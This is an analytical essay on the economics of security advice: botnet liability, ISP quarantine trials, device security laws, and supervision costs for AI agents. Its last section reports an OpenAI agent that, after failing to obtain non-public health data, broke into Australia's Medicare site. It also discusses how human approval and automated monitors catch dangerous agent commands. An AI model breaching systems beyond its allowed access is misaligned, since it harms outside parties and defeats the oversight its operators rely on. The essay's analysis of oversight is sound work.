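| Risk | Optimal in round 1 | Optimal in round 2 | What a mistake meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 33% | 46% | Too much protection |
| Medium | 48% | 58% | Too much or too little |
| Highest | 63% | 75% | Too little protection |

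The last column follows from a footnote in the paper stating that two-factor login was never worth the time at the lowest risk and always worth it at the highest. In *Do Users Make Rational Security Decisions?*, a poster about the same experiment, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson confirm that nobody who used two-factor login at the lowest risk had chosen optimally. Participants did poorly at the lowest risk because they were too careful, not because they neglected rare losses. Two-thirds of them used two-factor login, which Herley would have advised against.

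This fits prospect theory, because the participants read a description of the risk. The study is much weaker evidence about people who have used a bank account for ten years without trouble and have never seen a figure for the chance of losing money. Because the participants had at most $5 at stake, it also can't show how people behave when they could lose their savings.

The results also cast doubt on how closely participants followed the numbers. Since every mistake at the lowest risk was a decision to use two-factor login, about 67% of that group must have turned it on in the first round. At the highest risk, 63% did. If people were weighing the risk, far more should have turned it on at the highest risk than at the lowest. This seems to conflict with the paper's own statistical model, in which a higher stated risk made people more likely to use two-factor login. The second round is closer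 to the expected pattern: about 54% used it at the lowest risk and 75% at the highest.

Habit had a strong influence. The best predictor of whether people used two-factor login in the second round was their choice in the first, even though the researchers had assigned the risks afresh. This earlier choice alone accounted for about 35% of the variation in the second round. In the first round, the stated risk, the protection and whether people started with the $5 together accounted for only about 15% of the variation. In real life, someone who turned down two-factor login years ago, when their account held little money, might never reconsider.

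Other results fit Herley's argument better. People who had been slow to log in during the first round were slightly less likely to use two-factor login in the second, as expected if they took their own time into account. The researchers also estimated what would happen if Mechanical Turk offered two-factor login to its workers, assuming that a quarter had a 20% chance of being hacked each year and the rest 1%. If everybody used it, every 1,000 workers would spend $275 worth of time a week to save $148. If only those who stood to gain used it, they would spend $32 worth of time to save $128. The percentages are arbitrary, but the estimate illustrates how much better it can be to aim advice at the people most at risk, as Herley also recommends.

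### What people think the danger is

Outside an experiment, people have to work out for themselves what threats they face. Wash interviewed home computer users for *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (2010) and identified eight "folk models", or informal theories of how the threats work, which people use to decide what security advice to follow. Four concern viruses and four concern hackers.

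Some people thought of viruses as badly written software, and others thought of them as mischief. One group thought hackers were criminals who go after "big fish", such as rich people or large organisations. People who believe this have good reason to ignore most security advice, because they don't think they are worth attacking.

The big-fish theory is partly right. Criminals who must put work into each victim do look for unusually profitable ones, and most careless users escape harm each year. But the theory fails badly for botnets, whose operators will take almost any device that is easy to infect. Wash argues that botnets are hard to eliminate partly because they exploit gaps in theories like this one. Someone who expects a virus to damage their files won't look for one that leaves the files alone and attacks somebody else.

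People also seem to judge a risk differently depending on whether it comes from acting or failing to act. *ConGISATA* (2026), a paper on a game-based system for security training, reviews experiments in which people rated a passive risk, such as leaving a precaution undone, as less serious than an equivalent active one. In three further studies, people who tended to take passive risks were also less likely to follow security advice. Under Herley's condition the distinction shouldn't matter, because an infection takes just as long to clean up whether it came from opening a malicious file or skipping an update. This is a mistake in weighing the danger, and better statistics on infections might not correct it.

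*MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of research on human error in security, reports that people think harder about suspicious emails when they consider the threat more severe, and that people who rely heavily on rules of thumb are more overconfident. So users do seem to adjust their effort to the danger, as Herley says, but they go by their own perception of it.

### Paying people to run an unknown program

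Even people who recognise a danger may accept it for very little money. Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011), in *It's All About The Benjamins*, offered Mechanical Turk workers money to download a program and run it for an hour, without telling them what it did. The program was harmless, but workers had no way to check. The payment started at one cent and rose to a dollar over five weeks.

When the payment was one cent, 22% of the people who looked at the task ran the program. Raising the payment to five or ten cents made no real difference, but the share rose to 36% at 50 cents and 43% at a dollar. Half the downloads triggered a Windows warning that the program requested full control of the computer, but the warning had no noticeable effect.

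About 70% of those who answered a survey afterwards understood that running unknown programs from the site was dangerous, so ignorance doesn't explain much of this. People paid 50 cents or more rated the danger higher, on average, than those paid less, and were more likely to have an up-to-date version of Windows. The higher payments seem to have attracted more careful people, who took part even though they considered it risky.

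Christin and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that users attach no significant economic value to the security of their computers. If an infection takes 10 hours to clean up, worth $145 at Herley's rate, a dollar compensates for a chance of infection of up to about 0.7%. The workers could reasonably have thought the risk was lower than that, because they had to click through a consent form for a research study and other workers had called the task legitimate on forums.

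The one-cent payment is harder to defend. Even ignoring effort, it makes up for the risk only if the chance of infection is below one in 14,500. The workers also had weak reasons for trusting the program. They vouched for it on the forums because the researchers paid on time and antivirus software hadn't flagged it, but a criminal could have paid on time too, and antivirus software often misses new malware.

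Some workers may have thought they were protected. At least 17 ran the program inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates the program from the rest of the system, though they may have had other reasons for using one. Among those who appeared to have security software, 17.6% also had malware, compared with 11.6% of the others. Christin and colleagues suggest that people take more risks when they feel protected, as drivers may do in safer cars. But the difference doesn't establish that, because people might also install security software after an infection.

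Even a worker who correctly judged the risk to themselves might have harmed other people. If the program had been botnet malware, the worker would have been paid while strangers suffered much of the harm. The experiment therefore can't separate bad judgement from indifference to other people's losses.

### How much the experts know

The best defense of Herley is that the experts aren't reliable either. Redmiles and colleagues included a 20% risk in their experiment because people commonly cited it as the chance of being hacked, and an article they cite put the chance at one in three for 2016. Florêncio and Herley put the share of accounts hijacked each year below 5%. These figures may not measure quite the same thing, but a user who believed the popular ones would probably take far too many precautions.

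Experts also have an incentive to exaggerate dangers. An adviser who fails to mention a danger may get the blame when it happens, whereas nobody blames an adviser for the minutes that millions of people waste on precautions. Herley argues that exaggeration also does harm because people who hear too much about one danger pay less attention to others. If advisers exaggerate everything, users learn to ignore them. Certificate warnings may already have taught people to ignore security advice. Herley found no case of one saving anybody from harm, so users who had learned from experience to click past them were largely right.

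But the lack of good data also weakens Herley's argument. If nobody knows how many accounts thieves get into because of weak passwords, nobody can know that users have judged that risk correctly. The missing data are a good reason for advisers to be less confident, but not a reason to trust the judgment of users, who have less information than advisers and whose experience is mostly a few years without a loss.

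Herley told Dark Reading, for its article *End Users Buck Security Advice For Economic Reasons*, that he and colleagues at Microsoft were trying to measure the harm to people who ignore security advice. He also wanted to know whether hard numbers would change anyone's behaviour. Results from the simulated bank suggest that they would help somewhat, though people's earlier choices mattered more. Numbers could also discourage precautions, since someone who learns that phishing catches one person in 270 a year may decide to worry less about it. That would usually be sensible if the loss were 10 hours, but it might not be for someone who could lose their life savings.

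## Who should bear the cost of keeping devices clean

Herley's defenders can accept that neglected devices harm strangers and still reject the usual remedy of giving owners more advice. The harm is a reason for somebody to act, but it doesn't show that more advice would work. An owner who gains almost nothing from removing malware from a router has little more reason to do it after being advised again.

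Whether a security update is worth its cost can depend on who does the work. Suppose that without the update, one router in 100 would spend a year in a botnet, at a cost to strangers of $40, the illustrative figure from earlier. The average harm is then 40 cents per router. Checking for updates costs the owner $1.33 in time, so it isn't worthwhile even counting the harm to strangers. But if the manufacturer spends $200,000 on a patch that a million routers install automatically, the cost is 20 cents per router, which is less than the harm it prevents.

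### Charging whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

The least-cost avoider is the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. If the law makes that party pay for the harm, the party has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention costs less. Varian worked out when this rule gives the right result for security, and the conditions differ between the total-effort and weakest-link cases.

Under total effort, suppose two people gain *v*₁ and *v*₂ if a system works, which it does with probability *P*(*x*), where *x* is their combined effort. Person 1 finds effort cheaper, at *c*₁ per unit. Now charge person 1 the other's loss, *v*₂, whenever the system fails. If person 1 contributes *x*₁, their expected payoff is

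*v*₁ · *P*(*x*) − *v*₂ · (1 − *P*(*x*)) − *c*₁ · *x*₁

If *P*′(*x*) is the increase in the chance of success from one more unit of effort, person 1 stops when

(*v*₁ + *v*₂) · *P*′(*x*) = *c*₁

This is also the best level for the pair, because person 1 now takes both people's losses into account. (Varian's printed formula adds the charge instead of subtracting it, but his final condition is correct.)

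In the earlier example, 100 people each gain 10 if a shared system works and pay 1 per unit of effort. If the law charges one person for the others' losses, that person owes 990 after a failure. He or she will supply 6.9 units of effort alone, which reduces the chance of failure from 10% to 0.1%. After paying for the effort and an expected charge of about 1, that person still comes out ahead by about 2.

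If the 990 goes to the other 99 people as compensation, they get 10 each whether the system works or not, so they make no effort. This does no harm when the result depends on everyone's total effort, because one person can do all the work. But Varian warns that overly generous compensation could lead people to seek out injury, and that every failure would probably attract many plaintiffs asking for as much as possible.

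In the weakest-link case, one person who stops trying can make the system fail, so compensation that leads anyone to stop does real damage. This is probably why Varian finds that strict liability, which makes people pay for harm however careful they were, generally fails in this case. Fining all 100 people for the full harm to the others, with the state keeping the money, leads to too much effort instead. They would then all prefer an outcome of 6.9 units of effort each, three times the best level for the group.

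Varian's solution is a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of due care and only people who fall short of it pay damages. Suppose the standard is the best level for the group, where one more unit of effort from both people is worth exactly *c*₁ + *c*₂. If person 2 meets the standard and person 1 is below it, another unit of effort costs person 1 only *c*₁ but is worth more than *c*₁ + *c*₂ to them, because they would otherwise owe damages. Person 1 therefore keeps adding effort until they reach the standard. They gain nothing by going further, because person 2's effort would then be the smaller of the two.

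A negligence rule can still be harsh. If one of the 100 people finds effort five times as burdensome as the others do, a due-care standard of about 2.3 units would leave that person worse off than if the system didn't exist, and the rule doesn't require the others to compensate them.

Botnet floods are closest to the total-effort case, which suggests that whoever can prevent them at the lowest cost should bear all the liability. Varian notes that this rule is correct only in rather special circumstances, but total effort is one of them. An office network is closer to the weakest-link case, so a due-care standard suits it better.

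### Why victims can't practically sue device owners

The victim of a flood of traffic from 300,000 devices would have to find the owners, in many countries, to claim damages from them. An internet address usually identifies only the provider, and the provider often can't tell which device in the home is infected. A claim of $40 per device wouldn't cover the cost of a lawyer's letter to its owner.

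The law would also have to define when an owner is liable. Under strict liability, even people who bought a TV box with the XCPE malware already installed would have to pay. A due-care standard would spare them, but a court would have to establish what each owner knew and did. Claims over residential proxies can be much larger, but few households could pay them.

A charge on the owner's internet bill would avoid the courts. A former internet provider, commenting on Krebs on Security's Aisuru report, suggested adding $5 to $7 a month while a customer's devices misbehave. At $5 a month, half an hour spent cleaning a router would pay for itself in about six weeks, so it would be worth the owner's time. But the provider would have to detect the infection and deal with the angry customer, and the customer would still have to work out what to fix.

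### A trial of quarantine

Broadband providers are well placed to help because they can match an infected address to a customer. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues located 96 million internet addresses infected with Mirai, the malware whose leaked code Aisuru's operators later built on. Nearly 88% were on broadband providers' networks.

The researchers worked with a European provider that quarantined infected customers in a walled garden, which blocked their connection except to 41 approved sites, including webmail and online banking. Customers who tried to go elsewhere saw a page explaining the infection and how to remove it. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done, but they lost this option after two further quarantines within 30 days. Anyone who did nothing got their connection back after 30 days.

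The main study covered 220 infected customers. The researchers randomly assigned 123 of them to quarantine, an email or no notice for two weeks. The other 97 had gone into quarantine earlier and received a more technical version of the message. The table also includes two groups of the provider's customers who received no notice and weren't part of the 220.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
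|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine (randomised) | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only (randomised) | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice (randomised) | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Earlier quarantine | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Cheaper consumer brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

The 92% clearance rate among quarantined customers is much less impressive given that 74% of customers cleared the infection without any notice. Quarantine cleared about 18 more devices per 100 customers, but because the groups were small, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 33. But quarantine also cut the median infection from 66 hours to 26.

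Email made no measurable difference, which supports Herley's defenders. Only eight of the 16 emailed customers who were interviewed remembered receiving the message. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it gives little reason to expect much from more emails.

Many infections cleared in the group that received no notice, partly because Mirai ran only in memory on these devices, so restarting a device removed it. About 37% of that group's infections disappeared within an hour. Business customers probably restarted their equipment less often, which would explain their slower recovery.

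A restart doesn't fix the weakness that let the malware in, so these devices should have caught it again quickly. In the laboratory, six of seven vulnerable devices did, with average times ranging from two to 47 minutes. Yet only five of the 97 customers from the earlier quarantine reappeared in the infection data over the following five months. The researchers couldn't explain the difference, but the home results suggest that the engineer who told Krebs on Security that cleaned devices generally get reinfected within minutes was too pessimistic about ordinary homes, at least for Mirai.

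Customers often fixed the problem without understanding it. Nearly a third of quarantined customers reported running antivirus software on a PC, which does nothing for an infected camera. But about 40% disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who only got an email. Disconnecting a device requires no technical knowledge, though the owner loses the use of it.

### Two more studies of quarantine

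*Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018) followed 1,208 quarantined customers who had 38 kinds of malware among them, much of it on PCs. After their first quarantine, 69% stayed clean for the rest of the study, 4% got clean but later caught the same malware again, and 27% were still infected. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have recovered without quarantine.

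It did find that providers could be fairly lenient about letting people out of quarantine. Two-thirds of customers released themselves, and 71% of these had removed the infection, including a few who later caught it again, compared with 75% of those who had to satisfy the provider's staff. Checking everybody's work therefore seems to add little, at least the first time. Some customers learned to click through, though. By the second quarantine, people who released themselves while still infected typically left within four hours, half the time taken by those who removed the infection.

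Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues (2021), in *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, ran another randomised trial, with 177 customers. A mail server failed, so 43 people moved from the email group to the group that got no immediate notice, leaving only 16 in the email group. The researchers judged it acceptable to delay notice by two weeks because Mirai attacks mainly target people other than the owners of infected devices.

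Among the 95 customers who answered a telephone survey, 43 of the 50 who had received a notice got rid of the infection, compared with 23 of the 45 who hadn't. That gap of 35 percentage points is about twice the one in the earlier trial. Fewer people in the group without notice recovered this time, possibly because the researchers monitored for infections for two further months and counted any suspicious scanning from the home as a failure.

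Only 24% of those who received the notice took all five steps it listed, such as changing the device's password and resetting the router, though 92% took at least one. Rodríguez and colleagues estimated that completing all five raised the chance of a successful cleanup by 32%, while signs of competing malware in the home lowered it by 54%. About a third of respondents blamed a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. Attackers were exploiting a flaw in home-automation software often run on these machines. The flaw bypassed the password, so a new one wouldn't have kept them out.

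Quarantine looks effective in these results, but it may not be worth its full cost. If it clears an extra 18 devices per 100 customers quarantined, and each device would otherwise have cost strangers $40 over the next year, it prevents $7.20 of harm per customer. Half an hour of the customer's time is worth $7.25 at Herley's rate, and the provider's staff and the lost connection add to that cost. With the follow-up's larger gap, quarantine prevents about $14 of harm per customer. If the harm per device is ten times higher, which is possible, quarantine is easily worthwhile.

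### Malware that survives a restart

The walled-garden results for home devices are based on malware that disappears when the device restarts. Malware built into firmware survives a restart, and XCPE reinstalled itself even after owners deleted it. Almost none of those infections would clear by accident, and changing the password wouldn't help. Çetin and colleagues expected this kind of malware to lower their success rates.

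Quarantine might still persuade people to unplug an infected TV box, and this would prevent more harm per customer than quarantine did in the trials, because the box would otherwise stay infected. But owners give up much more by unplugging a $400 box than by restarting a camera, so some would release themselves from quarantine and keep watching.

Providers may also find these infections harder to detect. In the Mirai trial, the provider relied on reports from an outside organisation, which on a typical day saw only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' own monitoring found. That monitoring worked because Mirai constantly scans the internet for new victims, which a TV box doesn't need to do to carry other people's traffic.

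### Conficker after six years

The Conficker worm shows how long infections can last when clean-up depends mostly on owners. It began spreading between Windows computers in November 2008, using a flaw that Microsoft had just patched. By January 2009, a third of machines still hadn't installed the patch. Infected machines checked a new list of web addresses every day for instructions, so security researchers and companies worked out the lists in advance and took control of the addresses. This largely cut the criminals off from the infected machines but didn't remove the worm from them.

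*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected with the Conficker worm after six years. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year. At that rate, removing 99% of infections takes about ten years. In many countries, the worm disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it could infect, which suggests that people with infected computers were also slow to replace them.

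Several governments and industry groups set up national centres to pass infection data to providers and help customers clean their machines. Germany's centre offered free removal tools and a call centre. Asghari and colleagues compared clean-up rates in 62 countries and found no visible difference between countries with leading centres and the rest (*p* = 0.54). Only about seven countries had such centres, so the comparison could easily have missed a small benefit.

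Providers may have ignored Conficker because its operators had abandoned it. The German and Dutch centres said they had passed on the data, but nobody knows how many providers acted on it. Leaving the machines infected was still risky, because the weaknesses that let Conficker in could let in other malware. About 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker data. The overlap was 6% when the researchers compared addresses day by day.

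The countries with the worst outbreaks tended to have more unlicensed software. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable their copy. Asghari and colleagues concluded that automatic updates and clean-up that needs no action from the owner are among the strongest tools available. The evidence is indirect, since countries with a lot of unlicensed software also differ in other ways. But it fits the trials, where the least effective method was email, which leaves all the work to the owner.

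### What happened to Rapper Bot's devices

Police can instead go after the people who run botnets. In August 2025, American authorities charged the alleged operator of the Rapper Bot botnet and seized its control servers. CyberInsider's *US authorities shut down Rapper Bot malware and charged admin* reports that the botnet had launched more than 370,000 attacks on 18,000 victims since April.

The operation stopped those attacks but left the devices vulnerable. MEXC's *FBI takes down major botnet but accidentally frees 95,000 devices* (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that rival criminals rushed to take them over. A Google engineer quoted in Law in Action's *Overlords of the Internet* said that Aisuru's operators got more than a quarter of them and immediately began launching record attacks.

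A quarter of 95,000 is about 24,000 devices, or 8% of the 300,000 that Krebs on Security attributed to Aisuru that October. The takedown explains only a small part of Aisuru's size, but it also shows that arrests can't replace patches, because the next criminal who scans for the same unpatched router can use it. The pattern continued in March 2026, when authorities acted against Aisuru itself. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* reports that a new Mirai variant was already infecting exposed devices at about that time and removing rival malware from them.

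### Automatic updates

With automatic updates, the manufacturer pays to write, test and distribute each patch, and the owner does almost nothing. This is usually the cheapest way to fix a flaw that many devices share. However, the manufacturer's incentive is weak because it has already sold the device, the patch mostly protects strangers, and the customer may never know whether it arrived. Some buyers will pay more for a brand with a good record, but a low-cost manufacturer has little reason to keep supporting a five-year-old model.

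The main objection is that updates can do harm, either by accident, as in the CrowdStrike outage, or because criminals have taken over the update server. Updates also work much better before an infection than after, since malware can block them, as Conficker did by turning off Windows updates on the machines it infected.

### Internet providers

A provider that runs a walled garden pays for the system and the staff, and presumably recovers some of the money through customers' bills. Quarantined customers lose time and service. In the 2018 study, 27% asked for extra help and 7% wanted a paid technician. About 10% complained, including shop owners whose payment terminals had stopped working, and 3% threatened to leave.

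Customers' threats to leave matter because winning a new customer is expensive. If only one provider quarantines customers with infected devices, those it annoys can move to a competitor that doesn't. Çetin and colleagues call this a possible prisoner's dilemma. A duty on every provider would remove the competitive disadvantage but not the cost. In their paper on the Mirai trial, they suggest that governments may need to make providers partly liable, and note that many countries already have milder versions of such a duty.

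Large botnets give providers more reason to act voluntarily. Roland Dobbins of Netscout told Krebs on Security that providers now routinely see their own customers' devices send floods of traffic of more than a terabit per second, which can disrupt service for everyone else. He wants providers to block these floods as they leave the network. That would protect the targets without requiring anything from the devices' owners, but it wouldn't stop a thief from using the devices as proxies.

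When Krebs on Security asked American internet providers about Aisuru, Charter said it monitored its network for outgoing attacks and took action where possible. It also encouraged customers to buy trusted devices, use antivirus software and regularly download patches, which is the kind of advice people have ignored since Herley wrote about it.

One could reasonably object that cutting off a home's internet connection is too severe a response to an infected camera. One of the businesses that complained in the 2018 study was a small medical clinic. Providers could reduce the harm by warning customers first, as some in the Mirai trial suggested, and by blocking only the malicious traffic where they can identify it. A provider that can tell only that something in the home is infected may not be able to block so selectively.

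### Court-approved remote clean-up

The police can also remove malware directly. In December 2023, the FBI got a court's permission to delete malware from hundreds of American home and small-office routers that Chinese state hackers had taken over. Most were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. In January 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice announced a similar operation that had removed a spying program called PlugX from about 4,200 computers by triggering the malware's built-in self-delete command.

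Taxpayers pay for these operations, and owners don't have to do anything. An operation can be cheap per device if one command works on thousands of machines. Police have a strong incentive to act when foreign spies are using the routers, but probably a weaker one when somebody's camera is helping to flood a Minecraft server with traffic.

Critics object that the government is changing people's property without asking them, and that a mistake could break a device the owner depends on. Requiring a judge's approval and testing the command beforehand make a mistake less likely, but the owner still hasn't consented. The benefit may also be temporary. In the 2023 operation, the FBI blocked the routers from contacting the hackers' other machines, but restarting a router undid the block and left the router open to reinfection. An American court also can't authorise the clean-up of all the devices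 in a worldwide botnet.

### Manufacturers' legal duties

Product security laws are meant to strengthen manufacturers' incentive to secure their devices by setting minimum standards and fining companies that don't meet them. Manufacturers pay the cost first and probably pass part of it on to buyers through higher prices. Unlike the owner of a router, a manufacturer can spread the cost of one fix over every unit it sells.

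| Duty on manufacturers | Law | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No shared factory password; a public contact for reporting flaws; a stated period of security updates | Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 | In force since 29 April 2024 |
| Report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | EU Cyber Resilience Act | In force since 11 September 2026 |
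| Design products securely and fix flaws throughout a support period | EU Cyber Resilience Act | Applies from 11 December 2027 |

The British law's password rule addresses Mirai's original method, which was to try a list of common factory passwords. The law does much less about software flaws. A manufacturer must state how long it will provide security updates, but there is no minimum, so a company can comply by promising a very short period. A stated period might still help a careful buyer choose between two routers. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

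The EU's reporting duty has tight deadlines. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives baby monitors, smartwatches and apps as examples of the products covered.

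Reports go to the national response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment, and normally to the EU's cybersecurity agency at the same time. This could help providers and police learn about a new botnet sooner. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and anything they can do about it, so for now owners may get more advice.

Most of the Act doesn't apply until December 2027 (Heaton, 2026, *The EU clock that starts on Friday*). A manufacturer that discovers an attack today therefore has to report it, but the Act doesn't yet require it to supply a patch. Once the rest applies, manufacturers will generally have to support a new product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time, and install security updates automatically by default where suitable. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

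The later duties mostly won't cover devices sold before December 2027, and many of those will stay in use for years. If they disappeared as slowly as Conficker infections did in the median country, about a tenth would still be online five years later. Providers and police would have to deal with these devices, because the manufacturers will have little legal reason to.

Fines also have little effect on a company that regulators can't reach. The maker of the XCPE boxes apparently built malware into its own products, and a company willing to do that is unlikely to report itself within 24 hours. Both laws therefore put duties on importers and sellers too, since a shop in London or Berlin has more to lose from a fine than an overseas factory does. Neither law covers sales by American retailers to American households, which is how many Superbox owners got their devices.

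## AI agents whose mistakes land on outsiders

A router usually harms strangers only after a criminal takes it over. An AI agent, a system that takes actions such as running code or using websites, can also harm them by mistake. Failing to supervise an agent is the equivalent of failing to patch a router. The owner gives the agent broad permissions and rarely checks its work, because checking takes time and the agent usually works as intended.

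Some of the best figures on supervision concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Until August 2026, it asked the user's permission by default before running a command or changing a file.

### How often people approve

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of sessions start with the requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either started a session that way or told the agent to stop asking about commands.

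People also check less as they gain experience. Anthropic's earlier study, which The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describes this as a gradual build-up of trust. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, the study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

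A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they seem to read the requests that matter most to them. Their rate of interrupting the agent also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%, according to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki. Herley might reasonably say that they are moving their effort to where it does the most good. But interrupting helps only if the user is watching and sees the problem, and a user is more likely to notice that the agent has misunderstood the task than that it is damaging a stranger's website.

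An experiment gives more direct evidence of carelessness. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work, and once per session replaced a routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". It resembles the overuse of users' attention that Herley compares to an overgrazed pasture.

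The testers had little to lose by approving because the code wasn't theirs. People may be more careful with their own projects. However, the testers also knew somebody was evaluating them, which would normally encourage care.

### Minutes spent against expected loss

Suppose a programmer gets 100 requests a day, 230 days a year. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so this would be about one request every two and a half minutes. If reading each one properly takes ten seconds, checking takes about 64 hours a year. At $60 an hour, which is more realistic for a programmer than Herley's $14.50, that time is worth about $3,800.

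Suppose the agent proposes two dangerous commands a year, and each would cost the programmer $1,000 in lost work. Catching both would save only $2,000, which is less than the value of the time that careful checking takes. Clicking through each request in two seconds takes just $770 worth of time, but a programmer who caught dangerous commands at the testers' rate of 13.6% would save only about $270, so this isn't worthwhile for the programmer either.

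The figure of two dangerous commands a year is a guess, and the result depends on it. Careful checking would break even at about four a year, and clicking through at about six.

As with phishing, people can't easily learn from experience how often requests are dangerous. If two requests in 23,000 are dangerous, there is a 92% chance that the last 1,000 were all safe. Programmers may also never hear about harm to outsiders, so even years of experience might not teach them how often it happens.

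With these numbers, careful checking isn't worth the programmer's time if only the programmer's own losses count, but it becomes worthwhile for society once each dangerous command would cost outsiders more than about $900. A command that deletes the programmer's own files costs outsiders nothing, so checking for it still isn't worth the time, but one that publishes a customer database could easily cost them far more than that.

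### Replacing the requests with an automatic check

Having people check every action looks much less worthwhile when software can do it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second system reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) that Anthropic had shown to the testers. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943.

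The table applies these results to the same programmer. The checking is worthwhile for society when the loss to outsiders per dangerous command exceeds the figure in the last column. Careful checking is assumed to catch every dangerous command.

| How the programmer checks | Time spent per year | Own losses prevented per year | Outsiders' loss needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully, with no automatic check | $3,800 | $2,000 | $900 |
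| By clicking through, with no automatic check | $770 | $270 | $1,800 |
| Carefully, as well as an automatic check | $3,800 | $220 | $16,400 |
| By clicking through, as well as an automatic check | $770 | $11 | $66,000 |

Even counting harm to outsiders, there is a good case for eliminating constant requests but keeping a few. If only one request in 100 could do serious damage, reading just those would take $38 worth of time a year. If they included every dangerous command that the automatic check missed, reading them would save the programmer $220, so it would be worthwhile even without counting harm to outsiders. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

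An automatic check is like an automatic update in that the product's maker does the work. Anthropic has stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for the extra computing the check uses. It also benefits commercially from fewer interruptions, and reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. This gives it a reason to provide the check, but perhaps also to make it too permissive.

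Anthropic also found fewer accidents with auto mode in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Its harm scale also isn't designed to capture losses to strangers. It runs from changes that are easy to undo up to "company-wide, irreversible harm", such as leaking all of a company's source code. An agent that disrupted somebody else's service without hurting the user's company has no obvious place on it. The comparison also excludes harmful actions that users explicitly asked for, although a stranger loses just as much when the user requested the action.

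Users can also turn off the automatic check. That is reasonable when an agent can damage only its owner's files, because the person who decides also bears the loss. When the agent can reach other people's systems, their protection depends on an owner who saves time by turning the check off and may lose nothing by doing so.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* that the agent was researching public spending on medicines during a test run. It was an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

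Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June the agent failed to get non-public data from another health body, then turned to the Medicare site and got in. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email was sent.

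OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct implications were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In an early report, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, Hollingworth (2026) wrote that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

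Most of the known loss fell on the Australian government, and therefore on taxpayers. Services Australia's staff had to confirm the flaw, fix it and investigate overnight. The government then set up a taskforce and ordered a review involving several agencies. Services Australia had no say in how OpenAI supervised its agent, so the harm was clearly external.

The agency did end up with a safer website, and it is partly fair to say that it had left the flaw open and was lucky a criminal hadn't found it first. But it would have had the same benefit, with much less risk, if OpenAI had told it promptly. OpenAI had a record of the flaw for at least 29 days while the agency presumably didn't know about it.

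Having a person approve every run wouldn't have been practical. Spending one minute on each of a billion runs would take about 8,000 people working full time for a year. If the Medicare breach had cost Australia $10 million and had been the only incident in a billion runs, the average harm would have been one cent per run. A minute of somebody's time costs 24 cents even at Herley's rate, so checking every run by hand would cost more than it saved, both for the agent's user and for society as a whole.

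An automatic check that costs less than a cent per run could be justified. OpenAI's later review found the incident among billions of runs, which suggests that software could have flagged it sooner. Limiting what the agent could do on other people's websites might have prevented the incident, though strict limits would also make an agent worse at research.

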